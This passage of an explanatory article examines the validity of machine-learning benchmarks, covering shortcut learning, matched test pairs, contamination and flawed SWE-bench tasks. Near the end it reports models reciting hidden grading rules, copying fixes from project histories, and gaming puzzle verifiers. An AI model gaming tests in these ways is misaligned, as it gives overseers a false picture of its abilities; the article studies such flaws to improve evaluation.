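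For example, BioBERT's predictions in testing matched the labels on 15 positive and 299 negative pairs, or 314 of 352, so p_o is 0.892. BioBERT classified 6.8% of the pairs as positive, and 12.5% had positive labels. By chance, the prediction and label would both be positive for 0.068 × 0.125 = 0.009 of the pairs and both negative for 0.932 × 0.875 = 0.815, so p_e is 0.824. Kappa is therefore (0.892 − 0.824) / (1 − 0.824), or about 0.39.

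### Agreement with the surrogates

The table gives kappa for the surrogate with the decision tree.

| What the surrogate had to predict | Phosphorylation | ChemProt | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, training set | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| True labels, test set | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| The larger model's answers, test set | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| The larger model's answers, new abstracts | 0.85 | 0.44 | not tested |

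For phosphorylation, the surrogate scored 0.73 against BioBERT's test answers and 0.55 against the true labels. Words alone could not produce this match with BioBERT, since Naive Bayes by itself scored only 0.25 against BioBERT's answers. Elangovan and colleagues conclude that BioBERT appears to rely heavily on the distance and count features.

The 0.85 on new abstracts is weaker evidence about distances, even though it looks stronger, because Naive Bayes alone reached 0.77 there. Elangovan and colleagues drew these abstracts at random from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, and kept only answers in the top quarter for confidence. Many of the confident "no" answers probably came from abstracts that had nothing to do with phosphorylation. A careful human reader would also answer "no" to those, and a simple word count could predict that answer.

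There are other reasons to doubt that the gap between 0.73 and 0.55 demonstrates a shortcut. Elangovan and colleagues chose the features after looking through BioBERT's phosphorylation answers, which made a good match more likely. They also don't mention any separate data for checking the surrogates. There were only 24 positive answers to reproduce, so a flowchart with several distance features available could fit some of them by luck. The true labels also contain errors that no sensible rule could predict, which would lower the 0.55 even if BioBERT read every abstract properly.

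A more basic problem is that a surrogate can match a model's answers without using the same clues. Authors tend to name two proteins close together when they report a reaction between them, so even a perfect reader's answers would correlate with the distance between the names. Elangovan and colleagues argue from parsimony that if a simple rule reproduces a model's answers, there is no evidence that the model learned anything more. That is a reasonable default, but they concede that correlation need not mean causation and that settling the question would take further tests, which are hard to design. One option is to change the distance between the names without changing the meaning, and see whether the model's answer changes.

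The ChemProt and SNLI results showed no comparable jump, so only one dataset provides evidence that a model relied on surface patterns. The ChemProt and SNLI models may still have relied on such patterns, since the distance features came from inspecting a different task, and a large model may use thousands of rare patterns that a four-question flowchart cannot represent.

### The drop in precision on new abstracts

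In their 2022 study, Elangovan and colleagues ran ten copies of BioBERT over 18 million PubMed abstracts. They kept about 5,700 predictions, nearly all of phosphorylation, on which the copies were confident and consistent. Reviewers checked 30 randomly chosen phosphorylation predictions from this set and found 6 correct. The researchers compare this 20% with the 62.5% on the test set and suggest that reliance on surface patterns may explain the drop.

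The samples are small, but chance is unlikely to explain the drop in precision. The 95% confidence intervals (by Wilson's method) are roughly 43% to 79% for the test set and 10% to 37% for the new abstracts. The two precisions are not directly comparable, however, because the test set's 62.5% was measured before any filtering by confidence. When Elangovan, Li and colleagues applied the filter to the test set, only a handful of predictions remained, and all were correct, including three that were wrong according to IntAct's labels. The filter therefore worked on the test set but failed on PubMed, which makes the drop look worse.

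The mistakes do suggest that the model relied on surface patterns. Of the 24 wrong predictions, 19 came from abstracts that did not describe the predicted reaction, and 2 from abstracts that did not contain a word for phosphorylation. Separate software that identifies protein names caused the other 3. In one typical error, BioBERT linked the proteins IL3 and FLT3. The abstract mentioned phosphorylation of a mutant FLT3, in an experiment on cells that depended on IL3.

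The 2022 paper concludes that BioBERT found relevant abstracts but chose the wrong proteins within them, and had therefore learned "shallow features". It also reports that the abstracts that produced confident predictions used much the same vocabulary as the training set. This makes it less likely that BioBERT failed because the subjects were unfamiliar, though a comparison of word counts would miss other differences.

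Precision could also fall if true pairs were rarer, even if BioBERT worked exactly as well as before. On the test set, it flagged 34% of the true pairs (15 of 44) and 2.9% of the false ones (9 of 308). One test pair in eight was true, because the abstracts came from papers that IntAct lists for this kind of reaction. PubMed covers all of medicine, and the researchers tested every pair of proteins in every abstract, so true pairs could be rarer there. If only 210 of every 10,000 pairs were true, BioBERT would flag about 72 true pairs and 286 false ones at the same rates, a precision of 20%.

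Nobody measured the real proportion, and the calculation leaves out the confidence filter, which should have removed many false alarms. Still, the calculation means that the fall from 62.5% to 20% can't by itself show a failure of internal validity. The model is also an awkward example for Elangovan and colleagues' warning that good test scores can conceal shortcuts, because it misses two-thirds of the positive cases and so did not have a very good test score.

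### Earlier evidence from language inference

SNLI is a better illustration of misleading scores, despite the low kappas in the table. Its makers showed crowd workers a photo caption and asked for three new sentences: one that was definitely true given the caption, one that might be true, and one that was definitely false. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* that the workers' habits had left patterns in the sentences, known as annotation artefacts. Workers often wrote false sentences by adding a negation, true ones by using a more general word, such as "animal" for "dog", and uncertain ones by inventing a purpose, such as running "to catch a stick".

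A simple classifier that saw only the new sentence, not the caption, got 67% right on SNLI, where always choosing the most common label would get 34%. On MultiNLI, a similar dataset with more varied texts, it got about 53%. Gururangan and colleagues then split SNLI's test set into easy items, which this classifier got right, and hard items, which it got wrong. The best full model they tested scored 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. Artefacts therefore probably inflated its overall score of 86.5%, but it still did far better than guessing on the hard items, some of which may be hard for reasons unrelated to artefacts.

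McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) devised a more decisive test in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. They suspected that models trained on MultiNLI relied on a shortcut known as lexical overlap, which predicts that one sentence follows from another whenever all its words appear in the other. The shortcut correctly predicts that "The actor paid the judge" follows from "The judge was paid by the actor", but wrongly predicts that it also follows from "The actor was paid by the judge". MultiNLI's training set had 2,158 examples that supported the shortcut and only 261 that contradicted it. McCoy and colleagues therefore built HANS, a test set in which this shortcut, or one of two narrower versions of it, gives the wrong answer on half the items.

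BERT scored 84% on the ordinary MultiNLI test. On the HANS items where the shortcuts fail, BERT and the other three models tested mostly scored below 10%, although guessing would give 50%. BERT got every item wrong when the subject and object were swapped. These results are much stronger evidence that BERT had learned surface patterns than a surrogate's kappa is, because the shortcut and the correct reading predict opposite answers on these items.

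BERT did very well on HANS when McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 similar examples to its training data, an increase of about 8%, and it still scored 84% on MultiNLI. The improvement did not always extend to kinds of sentence missing from the added examples. When they left out passive sentences for which the right answer was "yes", BERT got all of those wrong, perhaps because it had learned to answer "no" to every passive.

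### Shortcuts in larger models

Newer benchmarks have artefacts too. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) examined TruthfulQA, a popular test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. Its current version pairs each of 790 questions with one true and one false answer. Without access to the questions, a simple classifier identified the true answers with 68.9% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. It used six features of the answers, such as length and hedging, and the number of negations mattered most. In HaluEval QA, a test of whether models can spot made-up answers, the false answers averaged 11.2 words and the true ones 2.3, so the same six features separated them almost perfectly (an AUC of 0.973).

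The problem remains when language models write the test items. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that classifiers could often label machine-written inference examples without seeing the original sentence, as they could with SNLI.

These audits show that a shortcut is available, but not that a model uses it. Negation is also a natural way to correct a misconception, as Namjoo and colleagues note, so its link with truth in TruthfulQA is not entirely an accident of writing style.

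Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, found a way to separate shortcuts in a test from knowledge a model already has. They gave a language model, Qwen2-7B, only the text from benchmarks that ask about images or videos. They trained and tested it on each benchmark's own questions using cross-validation, so, unlike the BioBERT surrogates, it was tested only on questions it had not trained on.

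On VSI-Bench, which asks about the layout of rooms in videos, this training raised Qwen2-7B's score from 24.7 to 42.7 without any video. More than half of the counting questions, for example, had the answer "2". On MMMU, which requires a lot of academic knowledge, training made almost no difference. Yet OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions without seeing the images, probably by using what it already knew rather than quirks of the test. That is still a problem for a test of vision.

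Brown and colleagues also found that a model had learned such quirks. They trained a video model on 10,000 extra questions written from VSI-Bench's templates, and its score rose by 20.4 points. When they hid the videos, the score still rose by 18.8 points, so most of the improvement apparently had little to do with what the videos showed.

In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) deliberately created a shortcut by training OLMo-2, a family of openly available language models, on facts in which each subject area had its own sentence pattern. The largest version, with 13 billion parameters, got 94% of questions right when they used their subject's usual pattern and 40% when they used another subject's. It also scored 93% when the researchers kept the pattern but replaced words with their opposites. Larger versions were no less prone to relying on sentence patterns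 than smaller ones.

This shows that such models can learn the shortcut, but the evidence that they learn it in ordinary training is less consistent. On a tweet-sentiment task, the score of an OLMo-2 model without the special training fell from 85% to 48% when reworded instructions followed another task's pattern. The score of Meta's Llama-4-Maverick did not fall on the same comparison, though it did on some others. The right answer to a garbled question is also not always clear. The reply "France" to "Where is Paris undefined?" may reflect a reasonable guess at what the user meant. Shaib and colleagues did not test reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering and are now the norm.

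Other studies have found shortcuts in a wider range of models. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 models that handle both images and text on 124 misleading patterns, and even the best often relied on them. Extra training on artificial examples helped with patterns the models had not seen before, but lowered their overall performance. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) reports systematic shortcuts on puzzles that require working out logical rules, in experiments that included OpenAI's GPT-5 models. The researchers could see only the GPT-5 models' answers, so they could not tell whether a model's reasoning included a shortcut as an explicit step or the model used it without stating it.

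## Matched test items as a control group

HANS exposed BERT's shortcuts because, on its items, a shortcut and a correct reading led to different answers. Elangovan and colleagues propose building a similar contrast into ordinary test sets by making a small change to each item and giving the model credit only if it answers both the original and the altered copy correctly. They compare this to matching patients in clinical studies.

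They illustrate the scoring with three pairs of sentences, which a model has to label as positive or negative.

| Original | Partner | Credit for the pair |
|---|---|---|
| "The movie is good." (wrong) | "The movie is bad." (right) | 0 |
| "The flower is pretty." (right) | "The flowers are pretty." (wrong) | 0 |
| "Tom did a great job." (right) | "Jack did a great job." (right) | 1 |

The model labels four of the six sentences correctly, or 66.7%, but only one of the three pairs, or 33.3%.

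The table includes edits that should change the answer, such as replacing "good" with "bad", and edits that should not, such as replacing "Tom" with "Jack". The first kind catches models that ignore something relevant, and the second catches models that react to something irrelevant. The email classifier that relied on the signature "FROM-ORG-A" would fail on both. If someone rewrote a happy email as a complaint but kept the signature, the classifier would still label it positive, and if someone deleted only the signature from the original, it would switch to negative.

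A single score for both kinds of pair can mislead. A program that answers "positive" to everything would get five of the six sentences and two of the three pairs right, beating the model in the table on both counts, but it would get every answer-changing pair wrong. *MemoReason* (2026) found that real models can also perform differently on the two kinds. It tested nine models on documents in which the researchers had replaced names and other details with fictitious ones. All nine reasoned significantly worse when the replacement changed the right answer, but only three did when the answer stayed the same.

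### Contrast sets and CheckList

Linguists have long used minimal pairs, two words that differ by a single sound, to show that the sound affects meaning. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to ten language datasets. Experts, usually the people who had built the dataset, made small edits to test items, and most of these edits changed the right answer. Most edits took one to three minutes. The experts did not check the edits against a model as they wrote, since that would have tailored the test to one model's weaknesses. A model passed a *contrast set* only if it answered the original and all its altered copies correctly. On film reviews, BERT scored 93.8% on the original test and 84.2% on the altered reviews, and it passed 77.8% of the contrast sets.

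CheckList, which Ribeiro and colleagues published in the same year, borrows from software testing. It lists abilities a language model should have, such as handling negation or a changed name, and supplies test cases for each. Elangovan and colleagues point out that people have to write these cases carefully and update them as models improve.

Both methods can reveal failures but cannot rule them out. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can write every variation on an item, so a model that passes may still fail on an untested edit.

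### Why a low pair score is ambiguous

Pair scores are lower than ordinary scores partly because a model must answer both items correctly to get a pair right. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 originals and 90 of their 100 partners correctly. It gets 90 pairs right if the errors on originals and partners fall in the same ten pairs, but only 80 if they fall in twenty different pairs. If errors on the originals are independent of errors on the partners, the expected score is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. A model that makes occasional unrelated mistakes would therefore be expected to drop from 90% to 81% even if it uses no shortcut.

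More generally, if a model gets a share *p* of the originals and a share *q* of the partners right, its pair score is at most the smaller of *p* and *q*, and at least *p* + *q* − 1 or zero, whichever is larger. If its errors on the originals and the partners are unrelated, the pair score is *p* × *q*.

Johnson and Marasović (2023), in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, calculate how a pair score compares with the scores an equally accurate model could get if its correct answers were scattered at random. Two of the models that Gardner and colleagues tested had almost the same pair score, 17.3% for a parser, which works out the grammar of sentences, and 17.6% for a reading-comprehension model. But the reading model got only about 40% of individual items right, so random scattering would give it about 16% of pairs. The parser got about 55% of items right and should have managed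 about 31% of pairs. (Both estimates assume that the originals chosen for editing were as easy as the rest of the test.)

In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the last phrase belongs with "talks", while in "They demanded talks with great urgency" it belongs with "demanded". A parser that always attached the phrase to the same word would get one sentence in each pair right but never both. When an edit should change the answer, a pair score far below *p* × *q* suggests that the model is ignoring the edit.

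### Comparing originals with partners

It is better to check first whether the model does worse on the partners than on the originals. *MamaBench* (Adewuyi, Sotome and colleagues, 2026) provides enough detail to do this. Its medical team wrote 217 pairs of cases about pregnancy and children's illnesses in the patient's or parent's own words. In each partner, they changed as few details as they could to make a different diagnosis correct. The table shows the results for GPT-4o using the paper's method of looking up medical reference texts.

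| | Partner right | Partner wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original right | 107 | 60 |
| Original wrong | 32 | 18 |

GPT-4o diagnosed 167 originals (77.0%) and 139 partners (64.1%) correctly. If its errors on the two were unrelated, it would get both cases right in 49.3% of pairs (0.770 × 0.641), and it did so in 107 of 217, also 49.3%. Adewuyi and colleagues emphasise the "bias trap rate", the share of correctly diagnosed originals whose partners the model got wrong, which was 35.9% (60 of 167). But GPT-4o also got 35.9% of all partners wrong, so its success on an original had no bearing on how it did on the partner. They also observe that every model scored lower on pairs than on originals, but a pair score can never exceed the score on originals.

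The fall from 77.0% to 64.1% is better evidence. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results, ignores the 125 pairs in which both answers were right or both were wrong. If partners were no harder than originals, the other 92 pairs should divide roughly evenly, as coin tosses would. The actual division was 60 to 32, and the test statistic is

(60 − 32)² / (60 + 32) = 8.5

By chance, a value this high would occur about 0.4% of the time, so GPT-4o really did find the partners harder.

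The partners might be harder for anybody, perhaps because they involve rarer illnesses, and the test cannot rule this out. Gardner and colleagues checked for this in four of their datasets by answering samples themselves, with nobody answering items they had written. On film reviews, their accuracy barely changed (94.3% on originals and 93.9% on partners), while BERT's fell by 9.6 points. On Quoref, which tests whether a reader can tell who or what a passage refers to, human accuracy fell by 6.8 points and the model's by 15.1, so some of the model's drop may reflect harder questions. MamaBench has no such human comparison.

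The choice of items can also create a drop in scores. Wen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Context Matching is not Reasoning*, tested eight models on altered medical exam questions, but used only questions the models had first answered correctly, so scores could only go down. The models' answers varied somewhat from one run to the next, so a few of the initial successes were probably luck. This is the regression to the mean that Campbell and Stanley described in remedial classes. McNemar's test avoids the problem if researchers keep all the pairs, because it also counts those in which the model got only the altered question right.

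It also helps to record which wrong answer a model gives. In *MedEinst*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 17 systems on 5,383 pairs of cases covering 49 diseases. GPT-5 diagnosed 54.3% of the originals correctly, and got both cases right in 15.8% of the pairs. After getting an original right, it repeated the diagnosis for the partner 51.9% of the time, although the decisive evidence had changed. With 49 diseases to choose from, that is unlikely to be random error. But the cases were unusually hard to tell apart, because Chen and colleagues selected ones in which the two leading diagnoses were almost equally probable, and each partner kept most of the original's symptoms. They don't report accuracy on the partners alone, so readers can't apply McNemar's test to the published figures.

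### Matching or experiment?

Editing a test item is closer to a true experiment than to matching. In Chapin's study of high-school graduates, each pair consisted of two people who could differ in ways that Chapin had not recorded. An edited item is made from the original, so the two are identical outside the edit. The same model can also answer both versions without remembering the first, as long as each is presented in a separate session. Shadish, Cook and Campbell considered such a comparison impossible for people. Random assignment is also unnecessary, because every item appears in both conditions.

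In this experiment, the edit is the treatment and the model's answer is the outcome. Elangovan and colleagues are interested in a different cause, what the model has learned, which the edit leaves unchanged. To infer what the model has learned from the edit's effect, researchers have to assume that a model would handle the edit if and only if it had the ability being tested. Like the "molar" treatments Campbell described, an edit also combines several changes. The experiment shows that together they changed the answers, but not which of them was responsible.

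### Variants of mathematics questions

A dispute over mathematics questions shows how this can go wrong. GSM8K is a collection of primary-school word problems that many developers have used to test models. In GSM-Symbolic, published in 2025, Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 of these problems into templates and generated 50 variants of each with new names and numbers. Models scored lower on the variants, and the researchers suggested that the models had a limited capacity for logical reasoning.

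Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test on 20 of the original 25 models and found two weaknesses in that argument. First, fifty variants of one problem are not fifty independent pieces of evidence, because a problem that is hard for a model will tend to be hard in many of its variants. When the analysis accounted for each problem's difficulty, only 8 of the 20 models showed a significant change. Second, the edit was supposed to leave the difficulty unchanged, but the numbers in the variants tended to be larger than in the originals. Adjusting for their size made the change non-significant in four of the eight models.

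These results weaken the case against the models, but a non-significant result doesn't show that there was no drop. A test based on 100 problems can easily miss a real drop of a few points. Generating more variants of each problem won't help much. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), which used similar variants to test methods for detecting wrong answers, notes that greater precision requires more templates, not more versions of each. The re-analysis also covered only older open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters.

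The drop is small for a newer model. Kutakh (2026), in *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, gave Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's cheaper models, 1,000 pairs from GSM-Symbolic. The model solved 97.9% of the originals and 96.6% of the variants. In 18 pairs it solved only the original, and in 5 only the variant. McNemar's statistic would be 7.3, which would be significant if the pairs were independent, but they came from the same 100 templates. Even if the 1.3-point drop is real, its size suggests that the model rarely relies on a shortcut that fails whenever names or numbers change. Contamination could have made the drop larger or smaller, since the model may have seen the originals, the variants or both in training.

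### Variants of medical questions

Many medical tests use multiple-choice questions, which allow a different kind of edit. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took 100 exam questions and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician then checked whether the new option was correct, and it was for only 68. Without that check, nearly a third of the edited questions would have had a wrong answer key.

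The researchers prompted all six models to reason step by step, and all six did significantly worse on those 68 questions after the edit. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, fell from 63 correct to 57, and Llama-3.3-70B, a standard model, fell from 55 to 29. Bedi and colleagues interpret the drops as a sign of pattern matching, since the medicine had not changed. But the edit did change the task, because a model that could previously pick the most plausible option now had to reject every specific diagnosis or treatment on offer. A model that had the relevant medical knowledge but a bias against choosing "none" would also have scored lower.

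*From Small to Large* (2026) removed all the answer options and tested twelve current models. Scores fell most for two versions of MedGemma, a model specialised for medicine, by 40.0 and 37.6 percentage points. This is good evidence that multiple-choice scores overstate how well these models can produce an answer unaided. It is weaker evidence that the models rely on a shortcut, because removing the options also removes the chance of a lucky guess and changes how answers are marked.

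Using language models to write the partners would save labour, but they often write them badly. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), six models each produced altered versions of 150 medical questions, and only 228 of the 900 versions (25.3%) were valid. The most common fault was failing to change the correct answer as intended. Another 26% of the invalid versions changed too much.

Even with sound pairs, a failure may have nothing to do with the edit. In *MamaReason*, Adewuyi, Adepoju and colleagues (2026) ran a model based on Google's Gemma 4 on the MamaBench pairs and limited the length of its reasoning. The model often reached the limit before giving an answer in the required form, and got 45.2% of pairs right. When the researchers prompted it to finish those answers, its score rose to 63.6%. Pair scoring magnifies this problem because one missing answer makes the whole pair count as a failure.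 Before this prompting, the model had given a usable answer to 78% of the individual cases, but to both cases in only 62% of the pairs.

### Training against spurious correlations

Edited examples can also serve as training data. In 2020, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton asked crowd workers to make the fewest edits to film reviews and language-inference items that would change the correct label. They called the result counterfactually augmented data. Training on both the original and edited versions weakens the link between the label and anything the workers left unchanged. If the collection of customer emails had one complaint signed "FROM-ORG-A" for every happy email signed that way, the signature would no longer help a model guess the label.

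Some methods train a model on both members of a pair jointly. Dua and colleagues tested one of these, contrastive estimation, in 2021 on ROPES, a reading-comprehension dataset. Adding it to ordinary training raised accuracy on individual questions from 65.7% to 76.6%, and the pair score from 52.1% to 64.7%. The benefit was smaller and less consistent when Johnson and Marasović examined the method on CondaQA, a dataset about negation, where its effects on pair scores ranged from a loss of 2.6 points to a gain of 3.1.

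Another approach aims to improve a model's performance on rare groups in the data. In the chest X-rays discussed earlier, patients with a collapsed lung but no drain were a minority, so a model could do badly on them and still have a good average. Group distributionally robust optimisation, which Sagawa and colleagues applied to large neural networks in 2019, gives most weight during training to whichever group the model currently handles worst. It raised accuracy on the worst group by 10 to 40 percentage points on one language task and two image tasks, but only when they also kept the networks from fitting their training data too closely. Otherwise, a large network can get every training example right, including the rare ones, which leaves no worst group to prioritise. Someone must also identify the groups in advance and label the training examples accordingly.

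Most of these gains are on new examples of the problem that the training targeted, so they are weak evidence of better performance on outside data. In 2020, Huang, Liu and Bowman found that models trained on counterfactually edited SNLI examples generalised no better than models trained on a similar amount of unedited data, and were sometimes less robust. One likely reason is that each edit changes only what its writer thought of changing. After extra training on HANS-like examples, BERT likewise failed on passive sentences of a kind that McCoy and colleagues had left out.

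### Six checks for internal validity

Matched pairs are part of a list of questions that Elangovan and colleagues recommend asking before blaming a model's failure on unfamiliar data. Many leading language models are closed, so outsiders can send them questions and read the answers but cannot inspect the training data or the model's internal numbers. The table shows which checks an outsider can carry out.

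| Check | Possible on a closed model? |
|---|---|
| 1. How many spurious correlations or wrong labels do the training and test data contain? | For the test data only |
| 2. Is the training data varied and plentiful enough to teach the task? | No |
| 3. How well does the training procedure resist spurious correlations and wrong labels? | No |
| 4. Do analyses of the model's behaviour reveal reliance on spurious correlations? | Partly |
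| 5. Are the experiments well designed and reproducible? | Mostly |
| 6. How well does the test set reveal what the model has learned? | Yes |

An outsider can do the first check by looking for patterns in the test, as Namjoo and colleagues did when they identified many of TruthfulQA's correct answers without reading the questions. The second check requires the training data. The third requires training a model more than once under different conditions, which outsiders can do only with open models, as Shaib and colleagues did with OLMo-2.

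The fourth is possible in a limited form. The surrogates for BioBERT needed only its answers, so researchers could build similar ones for a closed model, though these would have the same weaknesses. They can also read any reasoning the model writes out, but *MamaReason* cites research showing that such explanations can omit factors that influenced the answer. For the fifth, outsiders can publish their test items, prompts and settings, although a company may later change or withdraw the model they tested.

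Only the sixth is fully open to outsiders, so Elangovan and colleagues regard good test sets as the most practical option. A company with full access to its own model could attempt all six, but the researchers warn that the first four would still be difficult. Training datasets are very large, the tools for finding surface patterns in them are poor, and recognising a pattern as spurious may take expert knowledge of the subject.

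## Contamination, prompt wording and scoring errors in language-model tests

A test without spurious correlations can still give a misleading score. The model may have seen the answers in training, its developers may have picked it because it scored well on that test by chance, or the answer key may be wrong. When researchers compare two models, they may also give one a better prompt or more attempts. Some of these problems resemble threats on Campbell and Stanley's list. A model that has already seen the questions is like a person taking an intelligence test for the second time, and a change of grader is what they called instrumentation.

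### Test questions in the training data

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. Suppose a model can answer 60% of a certain kind of question, and has also memorised the answers to a fifth of the test. It gets every memorised question right and 60% of the rest, so its score is

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68

If a model with a true accuracy of 60% has memorised a fifth of the test, it would score 68%. The score rises by only 8 points because the model would have answered 60% of the memorised questions correctly anyway. Weaker models gain more from the same amount of memorisation. A model with a true accuracy of 30% would score 44%, while one with a true accuracy of 90% would score 92%.

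A model doesn't always learn an answer that appears in its training data. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measured the effect of exposure to answers using 2,048 new programming tasks, each with one value to fill in from four options. The right value depended on an arbitrary pairing that the task did not reveal, so a model that had never seen the pairing could only guess. Singh trained two versions of each model on the answers to opposite halves of the tasks, so that for every task one version had seen the answer and the other had not.

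The versions not trained on the answer scored about 25%, which is what guessing would produce. Exposure to the answer raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points, depending on the model and the programming language. Rewording the tasks barely reduced the effect. When Singh replaced the database or program with an equivalent one that had a different structure, exposure still added 2.8 to 5.6 points. This is good evidence that exposure caused the gains, because Singh controlled which answers each version was trained on. The size of the gains is less informative about commercial models, since Singh repeated each training record 32 times and tested only two fairly small models.

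### Ways of detecting contamination

The obvious way to check for contamination is to search the training data for passages that overlap with the test, but most companies keep that data private. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) also notes that a search for matching strings of words can miss paraphrased copies. Even a confirmed match doesn't show how much contamination changed the score.

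Another method is to write a parallel test with new questions of the same kind. If a model does much worse on the new questions, it may have memorised the old ones, or the new ones may be harder, as with the edited partners in matched pairs. Memorisation can also go undetected, because exposure helped on reworded tasks too in Singh's experiment.

Some benchmarks, such as LiveBench and LiveCodeBench, keep adding recent questions so that researchers can test a model on items published after its training data was collected. If the company reports the training date accurately, this rules out exact copies of those items in the training data. However, new questions may still closely resemble old ones, and their difficulty may change from month to month. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) also points out that people quickly copy new benchmarks into repositories, forums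 and other datasets, from which later models may learn them.

Recent evidence of contamination comes from models that recite the test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined four base models, which have not yet had the further training that turns them into assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base often wrote out other questions from the same test, in order and with their answers, and reproduced a misspelling, "examble". It recited 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and 80.1% of GSM8K. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base recited 9.1% and 0.8%.

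The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, marking every recited item as wrong.

| Base model | Original average | Recited items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

This correction moves ERNIE from first place to last, but it is too harsh. In the earlier example it would lower the score from 68% to 48%, when the model's true accuracy is 60%. Scoring each model only on the items it did not recite would be fairer. The published figures imply that ERNIE got about 86.5% of those right on GSM8K, compared with 92.4% of the ones it recited. That suggests a modest benefit from exposure, unless the model had also memorised questions it did not recite. This is quite possible, because failure to recite an item is only weak evidence that a model has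 not seen it, even though reciting a question and its answer word for word is nearly conclusive evidence that it has.

Finished assistants can also show signs of having seen test material. The same researchers tested Kimi K3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench 4.0, whose tasks involve working at a computer's command line. In 9 of 63 tasks, the model mentioned what appeared to be grading rules from the hidden tests, while an earlier version, Kimi K3, did so in one. An automatic judge made these counts, so they may contain errors. In a separate probe, the researchers asked the newer model to list its instructions for harmonising a melody in the style of Bach. It included the ranges of all four voices, which the hidden test checked but the instructions omitted. Textbooks give standard ranges for choral voices, so the model could have made an educated guess, but guessing is a less convincing explanation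 for the large difference between the two versions.

Developers can reduce contamination by removing test items from the training data. The benefit was already clear in image recognition. Liao and colleagues cite a study that found copies of 10% of the CIFAR-100 test images in the training set. Removing the duplicates lowered models' performance by as much as 14% in relative terms.

Test builders can keep their questions private. *M-GATE* (2026), a translation and grammar benchmark, publishes only a few sample items. But outsiders can't check private questions for mistakes. Secrecy also depends on who has access. The research group Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, nearly all of them private. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, OpenAI funded FrontierMath's development and has exclusive access to a subset of the problems.

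### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether models can fix problems reported in 12 open-source Python projects. For each task, the model's code must pass hidden tests taken from the project's own fix. Some tasks were unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, with three engineers per task, and kept 500. This selection, SWE-bench Verified, became a standard measure of progress in coding.

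In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a good repair did not need. For example, one set of tests imported a function called "get_annotation", but the task description did not mention that name, so a correct repair that used any other name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not specified in the description. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

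The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI had picked tasks that a strong model often failed. It represents 82 flawed tasks, or at least 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* had earlier estimated 5 to 10%.

OpenAI also found contamination. It had GPT-5 question three models (GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview) about each task for up to 15 turns, and all three reproduced details of some of the original repairs. Gemini 3 Flash gave details of one task and its repair when given only the task's ID.

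The two flaws make each other worse. An overly strict test fails a model that repairs the program in its own way but passes one that remembers the original repair. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter, "edit_only", that the task description did not specify, and the model's written reasoning included the possibility that a later version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark. That is plausible for the hardest tasks, but the audit did not measure how much of any model's score came from memory.

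OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, then withdrew the recommendation on 8 July 2026 (The Stack, *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*). OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated these, with a researcher making the final decision, and found 200 broken (27.4% of the 731). Separately, engineers reviewed the same tasks, with five engineers on each, and found 249 broken (34.1%). A different audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, judged 15 to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

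By then the best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 27.4% of the tasks were broken, 72.6% were sound, so at least 7.7 points of the top score came from broken tasks. Some broken tasks had tests so lax that an incomplete repair could pass. Models may have passed others by guessing, remembering or copying the expected repair. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

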